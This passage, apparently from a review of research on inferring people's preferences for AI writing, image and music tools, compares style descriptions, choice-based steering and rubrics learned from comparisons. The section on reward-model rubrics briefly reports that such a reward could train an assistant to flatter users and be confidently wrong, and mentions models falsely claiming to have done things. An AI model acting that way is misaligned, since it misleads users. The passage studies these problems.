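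The description also improved the results when the assistant already had the user's texts. It could add little information about the user, because it was a summary of such texts, but the model no longer had to find the pattern and apply it at the same time.

The average hides a large difference between models.

| Assistant | Texts in the prompt | PROSE's description | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.42 | 0.67 | 1.38 |
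| GPT-4o-mini | 1.36 | 1.08 | 1.49 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.40 | 1.19 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 1.32 | 1.35 | 1.57 |

All four models used the examples about equally well, but the stronger ones inferred much better descriptions. Adding the weakest model's own description to the examples made its results slightly worse. With GPT-4o, the description scored slightly higher than the examples, 1.35 to 1.32, but this difference is too small to mean much. It came entirely from emails, where the description scored 1.55 and the examples 1.40. On summaries, the examples still scored higher, 1.24 to 1.15.

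GPT-4o had a further advantage as the assistant because it also played the user. It was describing texts it had written, and it probably understood a phrase like "be sharply critical" exactly as the user did. This advantage cannot explain why the larger Qwen model inferred better descriptions than the smaller one, so some of the improvement must come from general ability. If the trend has continued, current models should infer better descriptions than any model in the table, but their benchmark scores would still be weak evidence of how well they infer real writers' styles.

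The kind of preference mattered too. With GPT-4o as the assistant, examples worked best for users with strong preferences about form, such as "write in the style of a tweet". The description worked best for users with preferences about tone, such as the sharply critical one, even though tone sounds harder to put into words than form. When describing form, the assistant often listed the parts instead of finding the one phrase that covered them all. For one user who wanted tweets, PROSE's description mentioned hashtags, emojis, capital letters and brevity after five rounds, but never tweets. An assistant given the examples could copy the form without naming it.

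Sixteen people also compared texts from the benchmark. They preferred texts written from both the description and the examples over texts written from the examples alone 69.4% of the time, and over CIPHER's texts 91.8% of the time. This supports combining the two, but nobody compared PROSE's description alone with the examples alone. The preferences also came from simulated users, so the participants weren't judging whether a model had captured their own style.

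Examples do not always beat inferred descriptions, even in simulation. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues ran the same methods on PRELUDE, summaries written from examples scored −0.71, hardly better than those written with no information (−0.74), while summaries written from PROSE's inferred descriptions scored 1.18. Unlike PLUME, PRELUDE uses edited drafts as examples, and its preferences are often close to what a model does anyway, such as being clear or concise. Either difference could make examples less useful, and the researchers did not separate their effects.

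### Real writers and newer models

Shashidhar, Chinta and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Human Preference Learning*, tested inferred descriptions on texts by real people: emails by Enron staff, Amazon reviews and articles from *The New Yorker*. A large model wrote its own version of each training text and listed rules that would have brought that version closer to the original. The researchers then trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, to produce such rules for new tasks, and a large model wrote from them. GPT-4o judged the results closer to the real text than results from a few examples in the prompt 62.0% of the time, and human judges did so 73.4% of the time.

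These writers' true preferences were unknown, so this is a better test than PLUME of whether inferred descriptions can work for real styles. But the two methods had different amounts of data. For *The New Yorker*, the rule-writing model could learn from about half of the magazine's 1,525 articles in the data, while the other prompt contained only a few examples. Those articles also had 401 authors, so the rules described the magazine's style more than any one person's. The advantage was smallest for product reviews, at 57% to 59%.

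With real users and only a few samples, the results are weaker. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, ran a simplified version of PRELUDE with GPT-4o and 30 people. Each person revised ten summaries for an assigned audience, either children watching television or busy managers. The assistant had the person's latest edits in its prompt for one group, kept a running description for another, and learned nothing for a third. The 13 people in the first group had no less to change at the end than at the start.

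The eight people whose assistant kept a description had significantly less to change by the end, but Gröner and Chiou don't trust this result. All eight appeared to have mostly cut sentences without rewriting anything, and this version of the system was slower, which may have driven away the more careful participants. The descriptions were also often too vague to use. One was correct that the user had shortened the summary significantly, but it didn't include a target length, and later summaries were no shorter.

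When GPT-4o played the users in the same study, both methods improved after a single edit. Its style was more extreme and more consistent than people's, which made it easier to learn. For the children's audience, its revised summaries averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's. Most of the evidence for CIPHER and PROSE comes from simulated users, so their reported gains are probably larger than real users would see. The human groups were small and people wrote for an audience rather than in their own style, so the study doesn't show how well either method works for personal emails.

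Imitating a writer from a few samples is still not easy for newer models. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six models available in January 2026. They gave each model three product reviews by the same person and asked for a review of a different kind of product. They did this for 100 reviewers chosen for their unusually consistent style. A program measured the stylistic distance between texts, and an imitation counted as a success if it was close enough to the originals to pass for the same author's work.

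| Model | Mean distance from the real reviews | Successful imitations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.30 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.49 | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.45 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.48 | 0% |

GPT 5.2 Pro, the sixth model, also never succeeded. Real reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and those by different people were 0.37 apart. Except for Gemini's, the imitations were therefore on average at least as far from the person's style as a stranger's review would be. The program may be stricter than human readers. Baumler and colleagues found that people judging their own edited texts were often satisfied with less.

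Gemini got closer largely by copying. Under each of two prompts, its imitations contained about 700 sentences identical to ones in the sample reviews. The reviewers' own texts shared only 58 with one another. Gemini also copied some sentences with a few words changed, turning "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part" into a sentence about "the developers". A longer prompt with style advice and a strong instruction not to copy hardly reduced the copying, and for most models it hardly changed the stylistic distance either. The advice covered imitating writers in general, so the experiment did not test whether a good description of the particular reviewer would have helped.

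## Steering generation by choosing among outputs

A writing assistant can learn from emails a person has already written, but someone who wants a particular picture or piece of music often can't make an example for a system to learn from. They can still tell which of several attempts comes closest. A system can therefore show them a set of outputs, let them pick or rank these without giving reasons, and generate a new set based on their choice, repeating this until an output satisfies them.

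The idea is older than text prompts. In interactive evolutionary computation, the user's judgements decide which pictures or tunes in a population survive, and a program combines and alters the survivors to make the next generation. The method suits pictures and music whose appeal users can recognise but not specify. Vox Populi, a system from 2000, composed music this way.

*Prompt-Optimized Music Generation* (Ohya, Ayedoun and Tokumaru, 2026) applies the method to the keywords given to a music generator. The user enters four keywords and the system adds four more. In each round, the user rates ten 10-second clips relative to one another. The system then replaces some keywords with similar ones, favouring words from clips with high ratings and avoiding words from clips with low ones. At the end, the user sees the final keywords, a description of their taste that they mostly didn't write.

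Of 15 students who tried the system, 14 agreed that the music had moved closer to their taste, and 13 felt that the final keywords described the music accurately. But the study had no comparison group, and the ratings couldn't show improvement because the students only rated clips against others in the same round.

### Turning choices into prompts

Li, Liao and Holz (2026), in *Preference-Guided Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, introduced a method called APPO, in which a language model rewrites whole prompts. The user begins by typing what the picture must contain, such as a cat on a chair. APPO assumes that people can name these objects easily, and uses their choices to work out the mood, style and details. It works as follows:

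1. A language model rewrites the user's prompt in nine different ways, and an image generator makes a picture from each version.
2. The user marks one or more pictures that they like. The rest count as not preferred.
3. The language model compares the prompts behind the two groups, taking earlier rounds into account, and writes down what seems to separate them.
4. The system prepares nine new prompts. It keeps the preferred ones, rewrites some of the rejected ones to be more like them, and creates variations on the preferred ones.
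5. The language model restores any required object that has gone missing, and the image generator makes the next nine pictures.

For example, a user might see pictures from two prompts, one for a rustic, sepia-toned crossroads and one for a vibrant cyberpunk crossroads, and prefer the first. The language model infers a taste for a vintage, natural look with golden light and rewrites the cyberpunk prompt to match. It also combines preferred prompts, which might produce a sepia crossroads in fog at dusk. If the user marked two pictures, the next nine prompts are the two that produced them, three rewritten ones and four variations.

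Rewriting the rejected prompts exploits what the user has already revealed, while the variations explore other possibilities. Too much exploitation soon produces nine pictures that look alike. APPO therefore measures how similar the rewritten prompts are to the preferred ones, and makes bolder variations when the similarity is high compared with earlier rounds. Suppose it has ranged from 0.80 to 0.90 and is now 0.88. That is 80% of the way up the range, so the variations should have an intensity of 0.8, where 0 means changing a few words and 1 means trying completely different styles. (The formula printed in the paper gives 0.2 here, which contradicts the paper's own explanation and is presumably a slip.)

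Li and colleagues tested each part of the method with simulated users, who always chose the pictures closest to a hidden target prompt. APPO improved the match by 19.6% over simple paraphrasing. The improvement was 14.7% with a fixed intensity, and less than 10% without either the rewritten prompts or the variations. APPO's pictures matched the target about as well as pictures made from the target prompt itself when the target added only a style of one to three words, and slightly less well when it described every object in detail.

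In all these tests, the target was itself a prompt, so a suitable description existed from the start. Real users may want something that no prompt captures. They supply no words after the first prompt, but the image generator still needs a prompt, so in every round APPO has to turn their choices into a written guess about what they want. The language model compares only the prompts, not the pictures. If a user likes how the light happens to fall in one picture and no prompt mentions it, the model can't detect that preference. APPO is therefore best suited to standards that a language model can put into words for a user who can't.

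### Choosing compared with writing

Sixteen people used APPO and three methods that required more writing. With PromptCharm, they edited the prompt by hand, helped by suggestions and information about which words affected which parts of the picture. With DSPy, they marked the pictures they liked and wrote feedback. With the third, they answered questions about what they wanted. They used each method once to copy a target picture and once to make a picture of their own choice. Each time, they stopped when they were satisfied or after ten rounds.

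With APPO, participants were satisfied after fewer than four rounds on average, compared with more than six for manual editing with PromptCharm. Some of this difference may come from seeing more pictures, because APPO showed nine candidates in each round and PromptCharm did not. DSPy, which also showed nine, is a closer comparison. Its users needed about as many rounds as APPO's but significantly more time, since they had to work out what feedback to write. That feedback may still have helped, because DSPy's nine pictures came from paraphrases of a single improved prompt and probably varied less than APPO's.

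Participants reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with APPO than with any other method. They rated their success higher than with manual editing or questions, and about the same as with DSPy. They felt less able to express themselves with APPO than when they could edit prompts or write feedback. When they made a picture of their own choice, they found the result more worth the effort with APPO than with any other method. When they copied a target, this difference was significant only in comparison with manual editing.

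### Showing a model its best and worst attempts

A language model can also use people's choices to revise a reward function. The hopping robot that learned a backflip from 900 choices had a reward model that began with no information about the task. In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead start with a language model that reads the simulator's code and a description of the task. In their method, In-Context Preference Learning, the model writes six reward functions as programs. The researchers train a simulated robot with each one, and a person watches videos of all six robots and picks the best and the worst.

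The model's next prompt contains the two reward functions behind those videos, data from training, and an instruction to write better functions. After five rounds, the person chooses an overall winner from the five best videos. Finding the best and worst of six takes nine pairwise comparisons, so the whole process takes 49 in total (five times nine, plus four for the final choice). The table compares scores on three tasks, where higher is better.

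| Method | Four-legged "ant" | Humanoid | Shadow robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best conventional method, with up to 15,000 comparisons | 9.4 | 6.2 | 0.3 |
| Language model's reward functions, no feedback | 9.4 | 8.3 | 9.5 |
| In-Context Preference Learning, simulated judge | 12.0 | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| In-Context Preference Learning, human judges | 11.1 | 8.4 | 10.7 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that their method needs at least 30 times fewer comparisons than conventional ones. But the language model matched or beat the best conventional method without any feedback. Most of the reduction on these tasks therefore comes from the written description and the model's prior knowledge rather than from more efficient use of preferences.

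Feedback improved the results further when a simulated judge always picked the highest- and lowest-scoring robots. Human judges helped less. Across five tasks, their feedback improved results by an average of about 18% over no feedback, but much of this came from a flying task with highly variable results. The average for the other four was about 9%. Even this gain may not be entirely due to the judges, because the human trials used GPT-4o, while the runs without feedback appear to have used an older version of GPT-4.

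It is also unclear whether the model learned much from the worst attempts. The researchers compared two simplified versions of the method, one with the worst reward function in the prompt and one without it. Leaving it out improved the score on four tasks, lowered it on three and made no difference on two. The results varied a lot between runs, so they provide no firm evidence that a ranked pair is more useful here than the best example alone.

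A harder test was to make a humanoid robot "jump like a real human". People understand the phrase, but nobody had a formula for it. The robot usually learned to jump by lifting one leg and pushing off with the other. In *ICPL* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, a volunteer passed over this in the first round and chose a robot that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before jumping. Of 20 other people, 17 preferred the result to the best jump produced without feedback.

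The volunteer recognised that a failed attempt was promising, although scoring by height alone would have ruled it out. The language model then turned the volunteer's choices into code, so the final standard is explicit even though the volunteer never stated it.

### Searching without a description

Liu, Ling and Jacobson (2026), in *GimmBO*, use rankings to search for a visual style without describing it at any stage. Their system works with adapters, which are small sets of changes to an image model's weights that make it draw in a particular style, such as vector art or papercraft. Users can blend styles by giving each adapter a strength:

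new weights = original weights + strength₁ × change₁ + strength₂ × change₂ + …

The effect of a blend is hard to predict or describe, and adjusting 20 or 30 sliders by hand is slow. With GimmBO, the user instead ranks their favourites from a set of pictures. GimmBO converts the ranking into pairwise comparisons and uses them to fit a model that predicts how much the user would like any other blend and how uncertain that prediction is. It chooses the next blends by adding a multiple of the uncertainty to the predicted appeal.

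Suppose blend A has a predicted appeal of 0.70 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and blend B has 0.60 with an uncertainty of 0.20. If the system adds the full uncertainty to the appeal, the totals are 0.75 and 0.80, so it tries B, about which it has more to learn. If it adds half the uncertainty, the totals are 0.725 and 0.70, so it tries A. APPO makes the same trade-off between exploiting and exploring, but with prompts instead of numbers.

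The search is practical only because most combinations aren't worth trying. Liu and colleagues examined 20,780 pictures from Civitai, a site where people share adapters, and found that users typically blend only a few, with strengths adding up to between 1 and 3. GimmBO therefore starts by considering only blends whose strengths add up to 2 or less. With ten adapters, this leaves about 0.03% of the full range of blends. After ten rounds, it keeps only the adapters in the user's favourite blend and adjusts their strengths more freely.

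Twelve people used GimmBO, sliders and an earlier gallery system to match target pictures made from 20 possible adapters. GimmBO's results were closest to the targets on average, and it was best at recovering the right adapters. But participants were copying a picture, and a program measured the similarity, so the study doesn't show how well GimmBO finds a style that someone has only vaguely in mind.

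The subject of each picture still comes from a written prompt, but the style exists only as a list of strengths, which the user can apply to other pictures to get a consistent style. A standard learned from rankings can therefore carry over to new subjects without anyone putting it into words, at least when it concerns visual style and the generator already has the necessary parts.

### Learning from earlier users

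APPO and GimmBO learn about each user from scratch. *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2025) introduced PASTA, which instead uses earlier sessions to decide what to show next. The user types a prompt of up to 12 words and sees 16 pictures in four columns. Each column is made from a different expansion of the prompt, but the user never sees the expanded prompts. The user chooses a column, and the process repeats for five turns.

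In each turn, a language model suggests 25 expansions, and a second model selects four that are likely to lead to a satisfying picture by the last turn. An option that is unlikely to be the user's final choice may still be worth showing because their reaction will help with later turns. The second model learns when to show such options from complete sessions, whereas APPO follows a fixed rule for how much to explore.

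Nabati and colleagues collected over 7,000 five-turn sessions from about 100 paid raters. The raters could also write a short comment each turn to guide the next pictures, but most didn't. From these sessions and other preference data, the researchers built simulated users with different tastes and generated another 30,000 sessions. Training a language model on the real sessions improved its results, and training it on both kinds worked best. Training on simulated sessions alone made the results slightly worse, so the simulation evidently missed something about how people choose.

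Knowledge of earlier users can reduce the number of choices needed to learn a new user's taste. The simulated users became more realistic as the researchers added types of taste, up to about 16. If all 16 types are equally likely, two perfectly informative choices among four columns would in principle identify a user's type. Real choices are noisier, and someone whose taste resembles none of the types will get a poor match.

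The same approach has produced one of the few direct comparisons between choices and people's own descriptions. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) had 20 people judge the same 600 pairs of app screens designed by language models. On average, two people agreed on the better screen only 62% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Their system has a new user make eight choices, which takes two to three minutes, and works out which earlier users they most resemble. It then ranks new designs by what those earlier users preferred among similar-looking screens.

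Twelve new users preferred the screens this system selected to screens generated from their own written preferences. This supports choosing over describing, but the system could also draw on 12,000 judgements by earlier users. Peng and colleagues' result therefore shows that eight choices combined with other people's tastes can outperform a written description, but it doesn't show that eight choices alone are more informative.

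Lack of vocabulary also doesn't explain why the descriptions failed. When 13 of the original participants explained their choices on the most divisive pairs, they repeatedly mentioned the same features: light or dark colours, the use of images, readability or polish, and simplicity or completeness. They differed in what they wanted and in how much each feature mattered to them. A new user could easily write "simple and readable", but might not know how much simplicity they would give up for readability until they had to choose between a simpler screen and a more readable one.

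### Choosing between drafts of text

Someone could steer a writing assistant in the same way, by picking their favourite of several drafts. The system could then put the preferred and rejected drafts in the next prompt, or write a summary of the person's taste and use that instead. Few studies compare these two options directly, and the closest ones also change something else.

In *FrankenReport* (2026), readers choose among three drafts of each section of an encyclopedia-style report, and GPT-4.1 summarizes each reader's choices in a profile of four to six sentences, followed by a short list of preferences. The profile takes into account how familiar the reader is with each topic, because differences in familiarity might otherwise look like differences in taste.

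Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) go further in *POPI* by training a model to write better summaries. The model reads whatever is available about a user, which may include preferred and rejected answers. It earns a reward when its summary makes a second model more likely to produce answers the user prefers and less likely to produce ones they reject. The reward is calculated with the formula DITTO uses.

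On four benchmarks, the trained summaries generally led to better personalised answers than untrained alternatives did, while taking up as little as a tenth of the space in the prompt. The summaries tended to become shorter during training, although nothing in the reward penalised length. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because keeping details that didn't help predict preferences did little to increase the reward.

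These results show that a summary can be an efficient way to use preferences, but they don't show that summaries are generally better than ranked examples. The model that wrote the summaries had been trained on many users' preferences, so it had learned what is worth noting about a person. A language model that is only given a few ranked drafts in its prompt has had no such training. In a fairer test, both methods would get the same amount of training and the same drafts, and the people who ranked the drafts would say which results they prefer.

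Gröner and Chiou compared examples with a running description for real people, but their examples were edits, not rankings. Their two prompts also differed in emphasis. The one with examples asked for a summary "based on the edits and revision by this user", while the one with the description told the model to follow the preferences closely and "strongly emphasize them". A difference in results could therefore come from the instructions as well as from the form of the information.

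### What choosing costs

Choosing an output is quick but conveys little information. The table shows the most a person could convey in one round if every possible answer were equally likely.

| System | What the person does | Possible answers | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' screen designs | Picks one of two | 2 | 1 bit |
| PASTA | Picks one of four columns | 4 | 2 bits |
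| In-Context Preference Learning | Picks the best and worst of six | 30 | 4.9 bits |
| APPO | Marks one or more of nine | 511 | 9 bits |
| GimmBO | Ranks the top five of at least eight | 6,720 or more | 12.7 bits or more |

The system may also be unable to infer why a user chose an output. One of APPO's two failures in 32 trials involved a participant who wanted many distinct features in one picture. They marked several pictures that each had some of these features, hoping the system would combine them, but the pictures also contained things they didn't want. APPO couldn't infer which parts they had liked. The participant could have named those parts in one sentence, and Li and colleagues suggest letting users read and edit the prompts in such cases.

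Richer answers also take longer. A round of ranking in GimmBO took 50.5 seconds on average, and a round with the gallery took 10.6. The extra time was worthwhile in that study, since four rounds of GimmBO got closer to the target than 20 rounds of the gallery. But 20 rounds of ranking take about 17 minutes, not counting the wait for new pictures, and the results typically stopped improving after about 15 rounds. With In-Context Preference Learning, people had to wait several hours between rounds while the robots trained. Text also takes longer to compare than pictures, because a person can take in nine pictures at a glance but has to read nine drafts one by one.

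Of the 15 students in Ohya and colleagues' study, four found the process tiring and seven did not, but those who went through more rounds reported more fatigue (r = 0.77). Tired users may choose carelessly or settle for something acceptable. The study didn't measure this, but it would make the last choices less reliable, when the remaining options are most alike.

What people want can also change as they see the options. Eight of the 15 students said the musical direction they wanted had changed during the session. This may benefit someone who is exploring, but it is a problem for a system that combines early and late choices as if they expressed one standard. APPO assumes that the user's goal stays the same during a task, and Li and colleagues suggest that future versions could give recent choices more weight. That would help the system follow the change, but it wouldn't show why the change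 happened. A student who ends up wanting jazz may have discovered a taste for it, or may have settled for it because the generator made jazz better than it made anything else.

Some choices are more stable. When Peng and colleagues showed 13 participants their earlier choices on the most divisive pairs and asked for reasons, the participants kept 92.7% of those choices. Seeing their earlier answers probably encouraged some of them to stick to them. They were also judging the same screens again, whereas the students heard new music in every round.

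Finally, people can only choose from what the system offers. GimmBO can't produce a style that its adapters don't contain, and Yu and colleagues found that their results depended on how varied the first reward functions were. In the test of DITTO, 500 choices between generic emails taught the model less than four of the person's own emails did. APPO's other failure was also of this kind. The participant wanted Jörmungandr, the giant serpent of Norse myth, but couldn't remember its name and described a big creature with a long, coiled body. Over ten rounds, APPO offered several kinds of fantasy creature but never the right one.

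## Turning comparisons into written criteria

The participant who was looking for Jörmungandr only needed someone to supply the name. Many standards that people seem unable to state may also just need someone to supply the words. A language model has a large vocabulary for what makes an answer or a picture good, so it can take a person's choices and suggest criteria that would explain them. A judge can then apply each criterion to the same options to see whether it leads to the same choices. If this works, knowledge that seemed tacit can be written down as a criterion without the person having to describe anything.

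### A rubric from 70 comparisons

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, provide some of the best evidence for this view. Their method, Auto-Rubric, adjusts the text of a rubric instead of a model's weights. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads a prompt, two answers and people's choice between them, and writes criteria that would explain the choice.
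2. A judge applies those criteria to the same pair. If it picks the preferred answer, the criteria go into a pool.
3. If it picks the other answer, the language model revises the criteria and the judge tries again, up to ten times.
4. After every ten pairs, the method selects a varied subset of all the criteria collected so far.
5. When new pairs stop adding variety, a language model arranges the remaining criteria under five headings.

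To measure variety in step 4, Auto-Rubric represents the meaning of each criterion as a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for criteria with similar meanings. A set of n criteria gets the score

½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n))

where the columns of E are the vectors, I is the identity matrix and ε is 0.5. The score is higher when the vectors point in different directions. If every vector has length 1, a single criterion scores 0.80. Adding one with an unrelated meaning raises the score to 1.10, while adding a reworded copy leaves it at 0.80. If the set already has two unrelated criteria, adding a copy of one lowers the score slightly, to 1.07. On a collection of human choices between assistants' answers, new criteria had stopped raising the score by the sixth batch. The process ended after 70 pairs with about 60 criteria, under headings such as factual accuracy, clarity and strict compliance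 with the user's requirements.

Xie and colleagues tested the rubric on four benchmarks. RewardBench2, for example, covers factual accuracy, following instructions, safety and mathematics. Every row of the table except the last two shows results for the same judge, Qwen3-8B, with different additions to its prompt.

| Judge | RewardBench2 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric or examples | 74.4% | 81.8% |
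| Five example pairs | 72.6% | 79.3% |
| Instructions that experts wrote | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| Principles from an earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI | 79.7% | 84.5% |
| Auto-Rubric, from 70 pairs | 80.9% | 84.6% |
| Trained reward model, Skywork (Qwen3-8B) | 78.2% | 82.0% |
| Trained reward model, Skywork (Llama-3.1-8B) | 86.5% | 90.9% |

With the rubric, the judge outperformed a reward model of the same size that had trained on 26 million pairs, about 370,000 times the 70 pairs behind the rubric. Xie and colleagues conclude that preferences are highly compressible. But the judge's earlier training had already brought its average within 0.2 points of that reward model's without any pairs, and the 70 pairs added less than three points. The other Skywork model scored much higher than the judge did with any of the texts. On RewardBench2, the prompted judges also took a majority vote over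 ten attempts.

The rubric also did better than unexplained examples in the prompt, which made this judge slightly worse than no examples. The rubric had an advantage in this comparison because it drew on 70 pairs, while the prompt contained only five. Still, when a judge makes poor use of even five pairs, a short rubric is a practical way to give it what can be learned from 70.

The check in step 2 is fairly easy to pass. After repeated revision, the criteria reproduced 95.8% of the human choices they were written to explain, but a model that knows which answer won can nearly always find a criterion that favours it. On pairs that Auto-Rubric had not used, applying any one of the five headings alone gave the right answer in only 59% to 68% of the cases where that heading favoured one side. The check removes criteria that fail to explain a choice, but the ones that pass may still not be the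 reason for it. PROSE's check against a writer's other texts is stricter.

Checking and selecting criteria did improve the results. With a larger judge, Qwen3-32B, accuracy on RewardBench2 was 75.6% without a rubric, 79.8% with criteria the model wrote in one attempt, and 82.3% with the full method. Criteria selected at random from the pool gave 79.1%. A rubric is also easier to move to a different model than a reward model's weights are. The finished rubric helped other models too, raising GPT-4o's accuracy from 72.0% to 78.6%.

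All four benchmarks mainly concern qualities that already have names, such as accuracy and safety. For fiction, the evidence from WritingPreferenceBench and LitBench is much weaker. Auto-Rubric supports the claim that people's standards for a useful answer fit into a page of text, but it doesn't test whether their taste in stories does too.

### Rubrics for pictures

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) extends the method to preferences about images and image edits. For each labelled pair, a model that can interpret images writes five candidate rubrics and revises any that fail to reproduce the labelled choice. Fewer than 4% of the candidates still fail after revision. The model then merges the rest into one rubric, and as few as 100 pairs are enough. Across four sets of preferences, the rubrics improved three judges by 1.7 to 6.3 points.

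The table gives accuracy on one of these sets, HPDv3, which contains people's choices between two images made from the same prompt. For the last column, the researchers added examples of human choices, with written reasons, to the prompt that asks for the rubric.

| Judge | No rubric | Inferred rubric | Rubric guided by human examples and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.2% | 70.2% | 85.0% |
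| GPT-5 | 72.4% | 76.1% | 88.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6% | 78.3% | 90.8% |

The best trained reward model in the comparison scored 76.9%. If the judges saw only the finished rubrics, the last column is strong evidence that words can capture much of people's visual taste. But the human examples came from the benchmark's own training data, and the researchers did not test them without the reasons or without a rubric. The choices, the reasons and the examples' similarity to the test could each explain part of the improvement.

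Much of the improvement also came from reducing position bias. Without a rubric, Qwen3-VL-8B was right on 84.5% of pairs in their original order but only 49.9% with the order reversed. With the guided rubric, these figures rose to 90.1% and 79.8%. The judge could evidently already recognize much of what people liked, but did not do so consistently.

Short rubrics may also leave out things that words could express. When the researchers generated 20 candidate rubrics per pair instead of one, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 69.8% to 74.4%. Writing down more criteria can therefore be enough to narrow the gap between a rubric and people's choices.

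### Putting a reward model into words

A company that already has a reward model trained on millions of judgements can try to describe that model instead. At OpenAI, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, did this with a method called ARGO, for Automated Rubric Grader Optimization. Given a prompt x and two answers, the reward model produces a probability that the first answer is better. A language model with a rubric in its prompt produces another. ARGO looks for the rubric that makes the two as similar as possible on average:

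minimise the average of KL(P_reward model(y₁ > y₂ | x), P_judge(y₁ > y₂ | x, rubric))

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the reward model gives the first answer a probability of 0.8, the divergence is 0 when the judge also gives 0.8, 0.19 when it gives 0.5 and 0.83 when it gives 0.2. A good rubric therefore has to reproduce both which answer the reward model favours and how strongly.

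ARGO repeats four steps:

1. A language model writes a number of candidate rubrics.
2. The judge applies each rubric to a set of answer pairs, and the rubric gets a score for how closely the judge matches the reward model.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the first model more likely to write rubrics like those with high scores.
4. The system reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the first model's prompt to reflect what worked.

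In one run of about 1,000 rounds, the early rubrics contained elaborate scoring rules, such as a cap on the overall score of any answer with an invented citation. Later rubrics dropped most of these rules and left the judge to weigh the criteria, and agreement with the reward model rose. The better rubrics thus listed what mattered but included little about how to balance the criteria, so part of the standard still depended on the judge.

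Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to reward models trained on two groups' choices between chatbot answers. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and Population B consisted of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The rubric for Population A began with relevance and concrete content, which were "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". The rubric for Population B emphasised giving exactly what the user requested, adding few extras, and being accurate. The groups judged different prompts and answers, so the rubrics reflect those differences as well as differences in taste.

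### What the disagreement means

For Population A, rubrics trained to match the reward model were about 76% accurate on new pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained on users' original choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model's labels work better because they smooth out noise in the choices. But the comparison depends on which labels they used to score the 64%, and they don't report this.

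Suppose the reward model agrees with users on 75% of pairs, and a rubric agrees with the reward model on 76%. If the rubric's disagreements with the reward model are unrelated to the reward model's disagreements with users, the rubric agrees with users on 0.76 × 0.75 + 0.24 × 0.25 of pairs, or 63%. So if the 76% measures agreement with the reward model and the 64% measures agreement with users, the two sets of rubrics could be about equally good at predicting users' preferences. If both figures measure agreement with the reward model, the reward model's labels produced rubrics that imitate it better, but don't necessarily predict users' preferences better.

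The remaining 24% disagreement also doesn't measure how much of the reward model is impossible to put into words. The reward model may score some answers almost equally. If this were true of 30% of pairs, and agreement on those were a matter of chance, they would account for 15 of those 24 points. ARGO also uses one rubric for every kind of conversation, which Sodhi and colleagues consider too coarse when preferences vary from task to task. The search may have missed a better rubric, or the judge may have misapplied a good one. The same caution applies to the gaps that Spangher and colleagues found between models trained directly on preferences and models restricted to written criteria and programs, since better criteria might have narrowed them.

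This search did not find a text that could replace the reward model, because a developer who used the rubric instead would get a different verdict on about a quarter of pairs.

### What people can notice in a rubric

The main argument for writing criteria down is that people can then read them and object. A reward model that predicted users' choices perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes, and people could not identify those mistakes from its scores alone. According to ARGO's rubric, the reward model for Population A favoured a confident tone and answers that accepted the user's premise, and tended to give lower scores to cautious answers and those that refused to guess. Training an assistant on such a reward could make it flattering and confidently wrong. The rubric for Population B penalised invented details and false claims to have done something, such as sending an email.

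Sodhi and colleagues found a similar problem with a reward model for web pages. Its rubric gave the most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one example, the reward model ranked a page with a more attractive layout higher even though its buttons were broken. The human raters had been comparing how pages looked, so they may have done exactly what the researchers wanted. But it is risky to use their choices as the only reward for a model that builds web pages. A developer who reads the rubric can see that the buttons need a separate test.

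For this benefit, the rubric has to describe the reward model correctly, but it doesn't have to predict better than the reward model. A rubric that agrees with the reward model three-quarters of the time could name "confidence" when the real cause is length or detail. The language model that wrote the rubric may also have named confidence because users' preference for confident answers is a well-known problem. Researchers could check by giving the reward model pairs of answers that differ only in confidence. Sodhi and colleagues also say it is still unclear whether deleting an unwanted criterion from the rubric would lead to a better assistant.

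### When a model's own criteria mislead it

Models can easily write criteria that sound plausible but make a judge worse. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) had two 8-billion-parameter models write rubrics for pairs of answers and then use them to judge the pairs. The pairs came from a difficult benchmark in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. GPT-5 rated the rubrics on how well they captured the prompt's purpose and separated the better answer from the worse one. The table shows accuracy on 300 pairs for which the model had written at least one good rubric and one bad one.

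| Rubric | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

The models could use a good rubric but could not reliably write one. GPT-5 had the right answer when it rated the rubrics as good or bad, so the rating method itself accounts for part of the difference between them. Even so, bad rubrics led the judges to choose wrongly on pairs they would otherwise have got right. Across four full benchmarks, self-written rubrics lowered Tulu's average accuracy from 55.0% to 52.8% and raised Qwen's only from 74.7% to 75.6%.

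Kawabata and Sugawara's method, C2, teaches a model to recognise misleading rubrics without any human ratings of them. The model writes 16 rubrics for each training pair, and the researchers measure how each one changes this margin:

m = log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

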